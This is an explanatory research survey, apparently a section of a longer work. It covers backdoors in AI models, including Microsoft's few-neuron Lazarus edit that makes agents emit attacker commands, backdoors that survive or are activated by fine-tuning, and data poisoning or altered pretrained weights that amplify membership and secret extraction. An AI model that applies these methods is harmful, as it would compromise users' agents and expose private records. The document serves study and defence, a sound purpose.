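On 10 November 2026, Microsoft announced that a much smaller edit could backdoor an AI agent, a model connected to software that carries out its commands. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), changing fewer than ten neurons is enough. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, call the method Lazarus. It uses *dormant* neurons, meaning that removing them barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. The edit makes a few of these neurons respond to the trigger and push the model towards the attacker's output, much as the ReLU unit does. It changes no other weights and no code.

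With Lazarus, the attacker can calculate the new weights directly instead of retraining the model, but the best results came after training only the edited weights for a few hundred steps. The table gives results for that refined version on two open models, with a short, harmless test output as the target.

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to fit the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
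| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Extra examples mostly reduced side effects for Nemotron, which has more than 12,000 neurons in the edited layer. The average *KL divergence* between the original and edited models' predictions on ordinary text fell from 0.018 to 0.0022, where zero means the predictions match. For Qwen, extra examples mostly made the attack work more often.

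None of the 2,169 ordinary Nemotron transcripts in one test set activated the backdoor, so the true rate of accidental activation is probably below about 0.14%. But an agent may call its model thousands of times, so the test doesn't rule out occasional activations.

The edits also had little visible effect on ordinary work. On a benchmark of 88 computer tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model attempted each task once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the original was correct in 61.7% of attempts and the edited versions in 57.5% and 60.4%.

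The attack success rates need more caution because they measure how often the model predicts the attacker's output in recorded transcripts. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that tests with freely acting agents would help establish whether the result extends to complete attacks. The output must also be in a format that the agent's software accepts as a command, and this format differs between products. When a single edit to Qwen had to work across many formats, it succeeded 26% and 75% of the time in two formats it had been fitted to, and 40% of the time in one it had not.

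An attacker needs write access to a model's weights to put a backdoor in them. The attacker could be an employee of the developer or someone who uploads an altered copy of a public model. An outsider could also get access through a compromised account or storage system, as Help Net Security notes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft has not observed real attackers using the technique.

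Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He pointed out that Microsoft's announcement recommended AI agents as auditors without giving detection rates. The research paper does report that a detector built with the help of AI agents flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones, without seeing the original weights. But all the edited models were made by applying the same method to three base models. Kirkwood also objected that an attacker could design an edit around the scanner, which this result doesn't address. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights.

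### What fine-tuning does to the rule

Many people who download a model will fine-tune it before using it. To see what this does to a backdoor, consider one training step on clean examples. Let *g*_clean be the gradient of the loss on those examples, and *g*_trig the gradient of the loss on triggered examples that carry the attacker's label. With step size η, the step changes the second loss by approximately

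−η (*g*_clean · *g*_trig).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is zero, the clean step leaves the backdoor as it was. If it is negative, the loss on triggered examples rises and the backdoor fades. If it is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor.

The ReLU unit is off on every clean image, so its weights contribute nothing to the sum. For the same reason, clean data never moved the trigger's weight in the one-weight model. If the victim fine-tuned on a million photographs without the trigger, the outgoing weight would still be 20.

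Hong and colleagues used this by setting a *guard bias*, a constant that brings the chosen units' output on clean images close to zero, so that fine-tuning would not change the handcrafted weights. The attacker calibrates it on a small sample of images, so a victim's data may still activate the units if they look different from that sample. Lazarus also relies on neurons that ordinary text barely uses, so clean fine-tuning would probably change them slowly for the same reason. However, the success rates above come from edited models without any further training.

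Attackers who alter weights to leak a victim's fine-tuning data need units that respond to the private records, so they can't use silent units like these.

The backdoor is less protected from fine-tuning if the unit's output on clean images isn't exactly zero. Suppose the unit outputs 0.1 on ordinary stop signs and its outgoing weight is 20. It then adds 2 to their score for "speed limit", which slightly raises the model's loss, so each clean stop sign pushes the weight down a little. With a step size of 0.1, and counting only the change to that weight, about 35,000 clean stop signs would bring it down to 10. At that point the model would be equally likely to label a triggered stop sign "stop" or "speed limit". The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a backdoor can survive a small fine-tuning job and disappear in a large one.

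Clean training can also disable a backdoor without changing its weights. In a deep network, the unit's inputs come from earlier layers, which clean training changes. If the sum on triggered images drifts from 3 to 2.4, the unit no longer switches on. Fine-tuning might instead make the network more confident about stop signs and raise the score for "stop" from 6 to 12, so the trigger's extra 10 points are no longer enough. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step. Shrinking by one part in 100,000 per step makes a silent unit's weights about 10% smaller after 10,000 steps.

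If the victim replaces the network's final layer, this removes the weights the attacker used to link the trigger detector to a label. The detector may remain, but training on clean data doesn't teach the new layer to link it to any particular label. This may be why the backdoor that Gu and colleagues carried over from US to Swedish traffic signs lowered accuracy in general rather than forcing a particular label.

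Backdoors in real models also vary in whether they survive further training. According to Zeng and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that backdoors planted in language models through fine-tuning could persist through additional safety training. One version of the command-writing backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also survived clean training, but the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama almost disappeared. Krčo and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed the backdoors that respond to one person's voice.

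The voice result fits the gradient argument. Every speech recording contains a voice, whereas a rare trigger phrase may not appear in any clean example. Clean recordings probably activate much of what the model uses to tell speakers apart, and correct transcripts train it to ignore the difference. The training data can also oppose the backdoor's target output directly. For example, Souly and colleagues used English answers to German questions to weaken a backdoor whose output was German. Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore depends on both the backdoor and the later training data.

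### Backdoors that adaptation switches on

An attacker can also try to make clean training strengthen the backdoor. In 2022, Ning and colleagues designed a *hibernated backdoor* that maximizes the mutual information between the gradients of clean and poisoned examples. When these gradients point in similar directions, a victim who trains only on clean data also moves the weights towards the attacker's rule.

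An attacker can also plant an incomplete backdoor that the victim's own training later completes. Yao and colleagues described this *latent backdoor* in 2019. For example, suppose the trigger drives an internal feature of a network to a value of 3, but the feature isn't connected to any label yet, so the trigger doesn't affect the output. Later, the victim adds a new label, and clean examples of it give the same feature a value of 1. Training on them raises the weight from the feature to the new label, say to 4. The trigger now adds 3 × 4 = 12 to that label's score. Clean training can complete the connection because this feature, unlike the silent ReLU unit, is active on clean examples.

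Help Net Security describes BadBone, an attack on image models, in *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The attack works only when the victim has adapted the model through *prompt learning* and the input contains the trigger. Prompt learning usually leaves the model's weights unchanged. Instead, the victim learns a small addition to every input that steers the model towards a new task, and matches the model's old labels to the new ones.

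The backdoor works like a unit that computes max(0, *t* + *q* − 1.5), where *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and *q* is 1 if the learned prompt is. The unit outputs 0.5 when both are present and 0 when only one is. In one test before adaptation, the trigger had an attack success rate of 0.10%, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, it was close to 99% on standard image tests, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same.

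These numbers explain why scanners had trouble with BadBone. Help Net Security reports that two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. Both examined models in which only one of the two conditions could occur. A third scanner, MNTD, caught the larger models but missed most of the others. Since prompt learning normally doesn't change the weights, BadBone also avoids the usual risk that adaptation will erase the backdoor.

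However, the attacker has to anticipate what the victim will do with the model. BadBone depends on the victim choosing prompt learning and using the label matching the provider recommends. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data but does need similar data. In one test with a poor substitute, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless for its real task, so the victim would have noticed. Security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

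The act of fine-tuning can itself be the trigger, as Krčo and colleagues note in describing work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026). This stretches the usual meaning of the word, because the condition is then something the victim does to the model instead of a feature of an input. One general way to look for such weights is to include an imitation of the victim's training in the attacker's own objective:

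total loss = *L*_normal(θ) + *L*_target(*F*(θ)).

Here θ is the weights the attacker will publish, and *F*(θ) is those weights after simulated fine-tuning. The first term is small if the published model behaves normally, and the second is small if the fine-tuned model gives the target output. Tests on the downloaded model measure only the behaviour in the first term, so the victim would have to repeat them after fine-tuning. The attacker doesn't know the victim's data or training settings, so the simulated fine-tuning may differ too much from the real one for the backdoor to appear.

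## Poisoned records, ordinary triggers and membership inference

An attacker who can add examples to a training set can use them to find out what else is in it. One of the strongest ways to do this is targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger and so is not a backdoor. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) added mislabeled copies of a chosen record to the training data, then tested whether the record itself had been there too. A backdoor attacker who poisons data has the same access, which raises the question of whether a trigger could reveal membership less conspicuously.

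### Why a wrong label exposes a record

The attacker has the complete record and its correct label, but doesn't know whether the victim trained on it. Adding correctly labelled copies wouldn't help, because the model would be confident about the record in either case. The attacker needs a training set in which one more correct copy makes a large difference to that confidence.

This works perfectly for one simple kind of classifier, the *k-nearest-neighbour* classifier, which finds the *k* training images most similar to the input and takes a majority vote of their labels. Suppose *k* is 5 and the target is a photograph of a ship. The attacker adds four copies of it, two labelled "ship" and two labelled "truck", plus one almost identical image labelled "truck", and then queries the classifier once with the photograph. If the victim's data contains the photograph, the five nearest images are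 the five exact copies, and the classifier outputs "ship" by three votes to two. If it doesn't, the almost identical image takes the fifth place and the classifier outputs "truck".

Neural networks don't vote like this, but a similar calculation applies to a network that simply memorises how often each label appears with each image. Suppose the attacker adds *r* copies of the ship, all labelled "truck". If the photograph is a non-member, every copy has the wrong label, and the network gives "ship" a probability close to zero. If it is a member, one copy out of *r* + 1 has the right label. With *p* as the probability of "ship", the total loss on these copies is

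−log *p* − *r* log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = 1/(*r* + 1). With eight wrong copies, the attacker would see 11% for a member and almost nothing for a non-member.

Tramèr and colleagues found roughly this pattern with a real ship photograph from CIFAR-10. Without poisoning, their models' confidence in the correct label was between 99.99% and 100% when the photograph was a member and between 99.98% and 100% when it was not, so nobody could tell the two cases apart. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, the confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% for a member and 0% to 2.4% for a non-member. The range for members includes the memorising network's 1/17, or 5.9%. The two ranges overlap a little, but any confidence above 2.4% pointed to a member.

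The poisoned copies make the model worse at recognising the ship in both cases, but they help the attacker because they also increase the record's influence. In the one-weight model, a training step on an example moves the weight in proportion to 1 − *p*. An image whose correct label the model already gives a 99.98% probability therefore has almost no effect, while one whose correct label it gives a 1% probability has about 5,000 times as much. The wrong labels turn an ordinary photograph into an *outlier*, a record that disagrees with what the rest of the data taught the model.

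The memorising network is too simple in two ways. First, it implies that one wrong copy is enough, since one already separates 50% from zero. A real network has also learned from thousands of other ships, and overcoming that knowledge takes several wrong copies. Second, the memorising network gives a member the same 1/(*r* + 1) even if each copy has a different wrong label. In the experiments, four copies with four different wrong labels did worse than no poisoning when false positives had to be rare. According to Tramèr and colleagues, different wrong labels make the model spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, and the correct copy barely changes that. The choice of wrong label matters little as long as every wrong copy has the same one.

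### How much more the attacker learns

The main experiment used 250 random CIFAR-10 photographs as targets and 128 models, each trained on half of the dataset. The attacker used the likelihood-ratio attack and added the same poisoned copies to the shadow models' training data, so that these models resembled the target model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 7% of members without poisoning. One mislabelled copy per target raised this share by three quarters, and eight copies raised it to 59%. Eight copies of a single target make up about 0.03% of the training data. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, poisoning raised the share of members found from 22% to 69%.

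Poisoning helped most against the records that were hardest to attack. Tramèr and colleagues selected the 5% of photographs on which the ordinary attack succeeded least often. Adding four mislabelled copies of each to the training data raised the attack's true-positive rate on these photographs from 0.1% to 43%. On the 5% that were most exposed, the rate started at 73% and changed little. Someone whose record looks like everyone else's normally has little to fear from membership inference, but that protection depends on what other people put in the training data.

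The attacker may not need shadow models. With 16 mislabeled copies of each target in the training data, the model's confidences for different targets moved to a similar scale. A single confidence threshold for all targets, nearly useless without poisoning, then found 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This could matter for large models, where poisoning a little of the training data may be easier than training even one shadow model.

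The attack still has practical limits. Each target needs its own poisoned copies, so the attack suits someone interested in a few particular people better than someone checking a million. The attacker must also know the target at least approximately. When Tramèr and colleagues used a similar-looking image instead of the original, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. They did not try to hide the poisoned copies, which anyone looking for identical images with conflicting labels would probably find.

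An attacker who controls enough of the training data can also mislabel it to expose many records at once. Suppose two hospitals train a model on their combined records, using a cryptographic protocol that hides each hospital's data from the other. Tramèr and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by giving each party 12,500 images. One party gave all of its images the same label, which raised the true-positive rate of membership inference on the other party's images from 9% to 16%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The protocol would not prevent this, because it protects the data during training and the leak comes from the finished model. The dishonest party can mislabel its data and still follow every step of the protocol.

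### Inferring attributes and extracting secrets

In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows that a person's record is in the training data and knows every field except one. Suppose the missing field is whether the person is married. The attacker builds both versions of the record and compares the model's loss on each. To strengthen the attack, they add equal numbers of mislabelled copies of both versions to the training data. These copies make the model's loss high on both versions, but training on the real record lowers the loss more on the true one.

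Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, with a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The missing field was gender. Without poisoning, the attack found 1% of the women at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It did worse than guessing gender from its correlations with the other fields, so the unpoisoned model seemed to reveal nothing beyond general statistics. The attack began to beat the statistical guess with four poisoned copies, and with 16 it found 30% of the women.

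A secret such as an account number has far more than two possible values. To test extraction, the researchers trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text. They hid a *canary* in the text, a made-up secret consisting of a 125-token passage followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker gives the model the passage, tries all million possible numbers and ranks them by the model's loss. The score is called *exposure*:

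exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

It runs from 0 bits, when the true number comes last, to 19.9 bits, when it comes first. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed.

| Attack on the six-digit secret | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Ranking by the model's loss | 3.1 bits |
| The same, with poisoning | 7.3 bits |
| With shadow models but no poisoning | 7.4 bits |
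| With shadow models and poisoning | 11.4 bits |

The shadow models correct for numbers that any language model gives a high probability, such as 123456. To poison the training data, the attacker chooses an unusual passage to come before the secret and adds 64 copies of that passage with a wrong continuation. Like the wrong labels on the ship, these copies make the model confident in the wrong continuation, so the true one has more influence when it appears. With both shadow models and poisoning, the attacker found half of the secrets within 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 for shadow models alone.

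The attacker's ability to choose the passage is a strong assumption, though an attacker might manage it by designing a form that other people fill in or by messaging the victim just before the victim writes the secret. When the attacker knew the passage but couldn't choose it, poisoning with shadow models reached 9.2 bits. Poisoning helped only if the attacker knew at least eight tokens of the text before the secret.

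### Exposing a class or a whole dataset

*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that target all members of one class, such as every airplane in the training data. The simpler attack adds airplane pictures with wrong labels. The model can then no longer use general features to tell airplanes from other things, so it memorises individual pictures instead.

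Their second attack leaves every label correct. It assumes that the victim uses a public pretrained network to turn images into features and trains only a small classifier on top. The attacker takes an image *x* of something else, say a truck, and an airplane *x*_base. They then search for an altered truck *x'* that solves

minimise ‖*h*(*x'*) − *h*(*x*_base)‖, with no pixel value changed by more than 16/255,

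where *h* is the pretrained feature network. The result still looks like a truck to a person and has the label "truck", but its features are close to an airplane's. The small classifier sees only the features, so for its purposes this is a mislabelled airplane.

With one poisoned image for every ten clean ones, the membership inference AUC against ResNet50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.60 to 0.93 when the poisoned images had wrong labels and to 0.86 when they had correct ones. The classifiers' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found only 7.4% of members with wrong labels and 1.7% with correct ones, compared with 1.1% without poisoning. These detection rates are low partly because Chen and colleagues used a membership attack without shadow models.

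The correct-label attack depends on the victim not retraining the feature network. When Chen and colleagues let training adjust that network too, the AUC for ResNet50 rose only from 0.584 to 0.592, as the network learned to place the altered trucks among the other trucks again. The wrong-label attack still worked after the same change, reaching an AUC of 0.94.

Poisoning can also reveal facts about a dataset as a whole, which researchers call *property inference*. Tramèr and colleagues credit earlier work by Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase with showing that poisoning increases leakage of such facts, for instance how common each class is. In a simplified example, an attacker wants to know whether 1,000 or 3,000 of the patients in a hospital's data smoke, and all the smokers are labelled "healthy". The attacker adds 2,000 records of smokers labelled "ill". A model that has learned only the label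 frequencies for smokers would then give a new smoker a 67% chance of being ill in the first case and 40% in the second. This prediction reveals the number of smokers in the hospital's data without identifying any of them.

### Limiting the influence of one record

If these attacks work by giving one record an unusual amount of influence, limiting that influence should weaken them. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by scaling down the loss of any training example whose loss exceeded a fixed cap. If the model gives a target's label a 1% probability, a cap of 1 cuts the target's loss from 4.6 to 1. Adding one mislabeled copy of the target still helped the attacker slightly, but adding more made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates.

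The cap did little against ordinary membership inference, and a cap of 1 had no effect on the attack in which one party mislabels half of the data. A much stricter cap of 0.001 reduced ordinary membership inference almost to guessing but lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Even with that cap, poisoning could triple the low true-positive rate.

Differential privacy also limits the influence of each record, and its guarantee still holds when the data are poisoned. Chen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers with an epsilon of about 3, which lowered the membership inference AUC under poisoning to about 0.53 for ResNet50. Accuracy under the wrong-label attack was about 74%, compared with 83% without differential privacy. A simpler penalty on large weights worked as well against this attack and kept accuracy near 81%, but it offers no guarantee against a stronger attack.

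*A Study on Differential Privacy for Poisoning-Assisted Membership Inference Attacks* reports protection at much weaker settings. In a training set of 50,000 images, 250 poisoned images raised the success rate of membership inference by 25.26%. With differential privacy at any epsilon up to 360, the rise was at most 0.94%. An epsilon of 360 gives no meaningful formal guarantee, so the protection probably came from the training method, which typically limits how far each example can move the weights and adds noise. The failure of this one attack does not show that the records were safe.

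### Does an ordinary trigger do the same?

Mislabelled copies can reduce a model's accuracy, which might alert its owner, whereas an ordinary backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged. If an ordinary backdoor also made members easier to recognise, an attacker could get the benefit of Truth Serum with less risk of discovery. Goto and colleagues set out to test this.

In the poisoning version of the membership game, the adversary sees the target record before training and sends the challenger a set of poisoned examples to train on. The rest of the game is unchanged. In Truth Serum, the poisoned examples are mislabelled copies of the target record. In the backdoor version, they carry a trigger and teach the model to give the target output. The target record itself carries no trigger.

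Goto and colleagues compared Truth Serum with four backdoor methods, using 20 ResNet18 models and the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every attack could add 250*r* poisoned examples, which for Truth Serum means *r* copies for each of 250 targets. Among the backdoor methods, BadNets and TaCT use visible triggers, though TaCT's works only on images from certain classes. LIRA and IBD use triggers that people can't easily see.

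| Training data | AUC of membership inference | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0.60 | 90.94% |
| Truth Serum | 0.92 to 0.98 | about 85% |
| BadNets | 0.55 to 0.57 | about 90.8% |

BadNets kept the model accurate, as the attacker would want, but made membership inference slightly harder. TaCT did not help the attacker either.

To find out why, Goto and colleagues compared the loss on members and non-members. Truth Serum separated the two distributions, as it had for the ship, but with the backdoors they overlapped much as they did in the clean model. The researchers also compared which neurons the target images activated. Poisoning a model with wrong labels made a target an outlier, away from other images of its class, while an image without a trigger stayed an inlier in a backdoored model.

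The one-weight model predicts this. A mislabelled copy of the ship contradicts the real record because the same input has two labels. Adding a visible patch to the ship labelled "truck" avoids the contradiction, since the model can classify the patched ship as a truck and the plain one as a ship. This separation keeps the backdoor hidden on ordinary inputs, but also prevents it from revealing whether those inputs were in the training data.

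Truth Serum can be less conspicuous than its accuracy figures suggest. Both research groups attacked 250 records at once to save computing time. The original experiments therefore added up to 4,000 wrongly labelled images to about 25,000 real ones, and accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. Someone interested in a single person would add perhaps eight, which would probably have no visible effect on accuracy, so the attacker would have less reason to use a backdoor.

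### How far the negative result reaches

Most of the evidence for this result comes from BadNets and TaCT. The models with LIRA and IBD backdoors had low clean accuracy, whereas a useful backdoor keeps clean accuracy high. IBD's trigger also barely worked, with an attack success rate of 12% to 16%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. A test with such a weak trigger can't show that IBD backdoors are harmless to privacy.

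IBD's AUC was 0.60 to 0.64, equal to or slightly above the clean model's. This may be because the model couldn't detect the faint trigger. An image with an undetectable trigger and a wrong label is just a mislabelled image, so the attack would begin to work like a weak form of Truth Serum. But a model with poor clean accuracy may also have a larger gap between members and non-members for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The reported figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

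Goto and colleagues were more cautious in the version published in October 2024 than in the March 2023 preprint. The published abstract describes the attack as unsuccessful "when backdoors are trivially used". It adds that backdoors with imperceptible triggers may still help membership inference in some specific settings, and calls these results promising. The explanation about inliers and outliers remains. The later version therefore supports only the narrower claim that ordinary visible triggers, used as they are, did not help on this dataset.

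The tables give AUC and accuracy but no true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so they don't rule out that the attack identifies a few members with certainty. The overlapping loss distributions make this less likely, but a handful of exposed records would hardly show in them. The result also comes from a single dataset of small photographs, CIFAR-10, and may not carry over to medical records or text.

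A model can behave normally on clean inputs and still leak information. It can give the same labels as before but leak through its probabilities, or through inputs that no ordinary user would send. Chen and Pattabiraman built such a leak by altering the training code, without needing to put a trigger in anyone's data. *Privacy Backdoors* applies the idea behind Truth Serum to pretrained weights, by making the model unusually bad at chosen records before the victim fine-tunes it. In all these attacks, unlike in BadNets, the attacker designed the tampering to react to the private data.

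### Marked records and other people's records

McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, conclude that records with a trigger leak more than ordinary ones, which seems to contradict Goto and colleagues. In an appendix, they tested membership inference on MNIST, where it usually does little better than guessing because handwritten digits look so similar. They put a trigger on every training image of the digit 0 and left the labels unchanged. They trained two shadow models on data altered in the same way, used their outputs to train a membership classifier, and applied it to the target model. The classifier did better than one trained and tested without triggers.

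The test used only one digit and two shadow models, and its description doesn't make clear whether the non-members also carried the trigger. If they didn't, the classifier could have succeeded by detecting the trigger, which requires no knowledge of the training data. The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it.

Even if it is right, it doesn't conflict with the result for BadNets. McGaughey and colleagues asked whether someone can tell from a model that it trained on the records with the trigger, while Goto and colleagues asked whether those records make it possible to learn anything about the other records. In the one-weight model, about 50 poisoned records raised the target label's probability on triggered inputs from 1.8% to 50%, so anyone who knows the trigger can check whether the victim used them. Another person's clean record doesn't change the trigger's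 weight, so the same query gives no information about that person.

The weight is also better evidence about the set of marked records than about any one of them. If the victim had trained on 49 of the 50, the probability would be only about one percentage point lower, too small a difference to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Evidence about the whole set is enough for McGaughey and colleagues' purpose. Their attacker takes part in *federated learning*, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and wants to know whether the poisoned contribution affected the shared model or was filtered out.

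It is also enough for a data owner who suspects that a company trained on their pictures. In *Hide in Plain Sight*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) have the owner mark some of their own images before publishing them, and call the test a membership inference attack even though the owner is the "attacker". A successful test reveals that the company used those images and exposes nobody else's data. Some researchers also poison a training set to check a claim of differential privacy. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish these checks from their own attack, Truth Serum, because the checks measure how much the poisoned records themselves leak, whereas Truth Serum harms people who had no part in the poisoning.

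The phrase "backdoor membership inference" can therefore describe either a way to trace one's own data or a way to spy on someone else's, and a high success rate at the first doesn't show that the second works. To show that an attack threatens other people's privacy, a study must measure its success on records that the attacker neither supplied nor marked. There is strong evidence of this kind for mislabelled copies on images, tables and text, but the evidence for ordinary triggers is weak and comes from two backdoors that did not work properly.

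## Pretrained models altered to reveal which records were used for fine-tuning

The attacker in *Truth Serum* has to get mislabelled records into the victim's training data. Companies usually fine-tune on data they have collected and checked themselves, so an outsider often can't do this. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues instead have the attacker alter a pretrained model, which the victim then fine-tunes on clean private data. This alteration is called a *privacy backdoor*. The fine-tuned model can work as well as one built from an unaltered pretrained model while leaking more about its fine-tuning data.

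The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker chooses target records that the victim may hold, such as passages from a proprietary document. They take an honest pretrained model, train it a little further to change its loss on the targets, and publish the result.
2. The victim downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data that may include some of the targets, and lets people query it.
3. The attacker queries the fine-tuned model with each target, works out the loss from the probabilities it returns, and guesses whether the target is a member.

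The attacker has no access to the private dataset and no control over the fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues also rule out changes to the network's architecture, because a victim is more likely to notice strange code than strange weights. Besides the target records, the attacker needs *auxiliary* records of the same general kind to keep the model useful.

### Changing the loss in advance

For image models, the attacker trains the pretrained model to minimise

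α × (average loss on auxiliary records) − (1 − α) × (average loss on target records).

The first term keeps the model working normally. The minus sign before the second term makes training raise the loss on the targets, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so training could raise the targets' loss indefinitely. Wen and colleagues set α to 0.5 and stopped after 1,000 steps.

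Fine-tuning then lowers the loss on any target that the victim's data contains. As in Truth Serum, the drop is large because a record that the model gets badly wrong has a large gradient. The loss on targets outside the victim's data also falls somewhat, because the model trains on similar records, but it stays higher.

Raising the loss worked much less well on language models, perhaps because their loss is harder to push as high. For these models, Wen and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus, so that the model memorises every target before the victim downloads it. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of the targets that are in the victim's data. The model gradually forgets the other targets, and their loss rises.

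Invented numbers show why opposite changes can both work:

| Change before release | Is the target in the victim's data? | Loss in the published model | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss raised | Yes | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Loss raised | No | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Loss lowered | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss lowered | No | 0.1 | 1.5 |

A threshold of 2 separates members from non-members in the first pair, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them in the second. With an unaltered model, both targets might start at a loss of 3.0 and end at 0.4 and 0.6, and ordinary differences between records would easily hide that gap. The alteration probably also helps by giving all targets a similar starting loss, so easy and hard records no longer need separate thresholds.

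### Results on images and text

The image experiments used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker had 1,000 targets and a random tenth of the dataset as auxiliary records, and the victim fine-tuned on a random half of the dataset. Wen and colleagues then ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 16 shadow models. A real attacker would have to guess the victim's training settings to build these models, but Carlini and colleagues found that the attack still works, though less well, when the attacker guesses the architecture, optimiser or data augmentation wrongly.

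For text, the main model was GPT-Neo-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. Wen and colleagues planted ten copies each of 1,000 personal records from the public dataset ai4Privacy in Wikipedia text, and targeted 500 of the records. They ran a similar test with simpler, invented records of names, addresses and phone numbers. In a medical test, they fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a model pretrained on hospital notes, on newer notes from the MIMIC-IV collection. They planted 150 invented records in these notes, each linking a fake patient to a rare disease, and targeted 75. The attack on the language models ranked records by loss, without using shadow models.

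| Fine-tuning data | Members found at 1% false positives, honest model | Altered model | AUC, honest model | AUC, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Simple invented records | 24.2% | 96.3% | 0.87 | 0.998 |
| ai4Privacy records | 4.9% | 87.4% | 0.86 | 0.995 |
| MIMIC-IV | 2.4% | 93.3% | 0.52 | 0.99 |

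Without any alteration to the pretrained model, the membership inference attack on the ai4Privacy records already had an AUC of 0.86, but it found fewer than 5% of the records used for fine-tuning when false positives had to be rare. Altering the pretrained model raised that share almost eighteenfold.

A victim who checked only accuracy would have little reason to suspect an attack. After fine-tuning, the altered CLIP models' accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of the unaltered models on all three image datasets. Before fine-tuning, it was up to two points lower on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and two points higher on CIFAR-100. On the Wikipedia text, the language model altered for the ai4Privacy records had the same validation loss as the unaltered model before and after fine-tuning. For the image models, a smaller α makes the attack stronger but lowers accuracy more.

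### What the victim's own choices change

The attacker doesn't know how the victim will fine-tune the model or serve it to users, so Wen and colleagues tested several possibilities on the ai4Privacy records. One was *LoRA*, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Another was *quantisation*, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits.

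| Fine-tuning and deployment | Members found at 1% false positives, honest model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| All weights trained, random noise added to word embeddings | 4.8% | 72.5% |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| LoRA on an 8-bit model | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| All weights trained, then stored in 8 bits | 4.9% | 69.6% |
| All weights trained, then stored in 4 bits | 4.5% | 15.0% |
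| All weights trained, only the five highest probabilities shown | 2.8% | 44.8% |

LoRA weakens the attack, probably because the model changes less and so forgets less about the targets that the victim didn't use. With LoRA on a 4-bit model, the attack's AUC on the altered model falls to 0.70, the level of an unaltered model with all its weights trained. Some leakage remains, since an unaltered model fine-tuned in the same way has an AUC of 0.58. Storing a fully fine-tuned model in 4 bits also helps, but it noticeably reduces the model's quality, raising validation loss from 3.19 to 3.58.

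Longer fine-tuning did not remove the effect. Wen and colleagues report that the attack still found a large share of members after 20,000 steps.

The attack also exposed records that the attacker had not targeted. At the same false-positive rate, it found 66.4% of members among other ai4Privacy records. (The paper prints "0.664%", but the figures it compares this with are fractions.) An attacker may therefore be able to prepare the model with similar records and choose some targets after publishing it, though they would still need a person's record to make the query. These other records came from the same source as the targets and had similar content, so the result may not extend to different kinds of records.

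### How much the alteration adds

Each planted record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, whereas a real person's record may appear only once. Repetition also makes a record easier for an unaltered model to memorise, so the comparison between the two models is fair, but the measured rates may be higher than they would be for records that appear once.

The models were also small by current standards. The largest language model Wen and colleagues tested had 2.7 billion parameters. Among the models they tested, larger ones tended to memorise more, with one exception. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says it has yet to be verified that the attack works on larger models than these.

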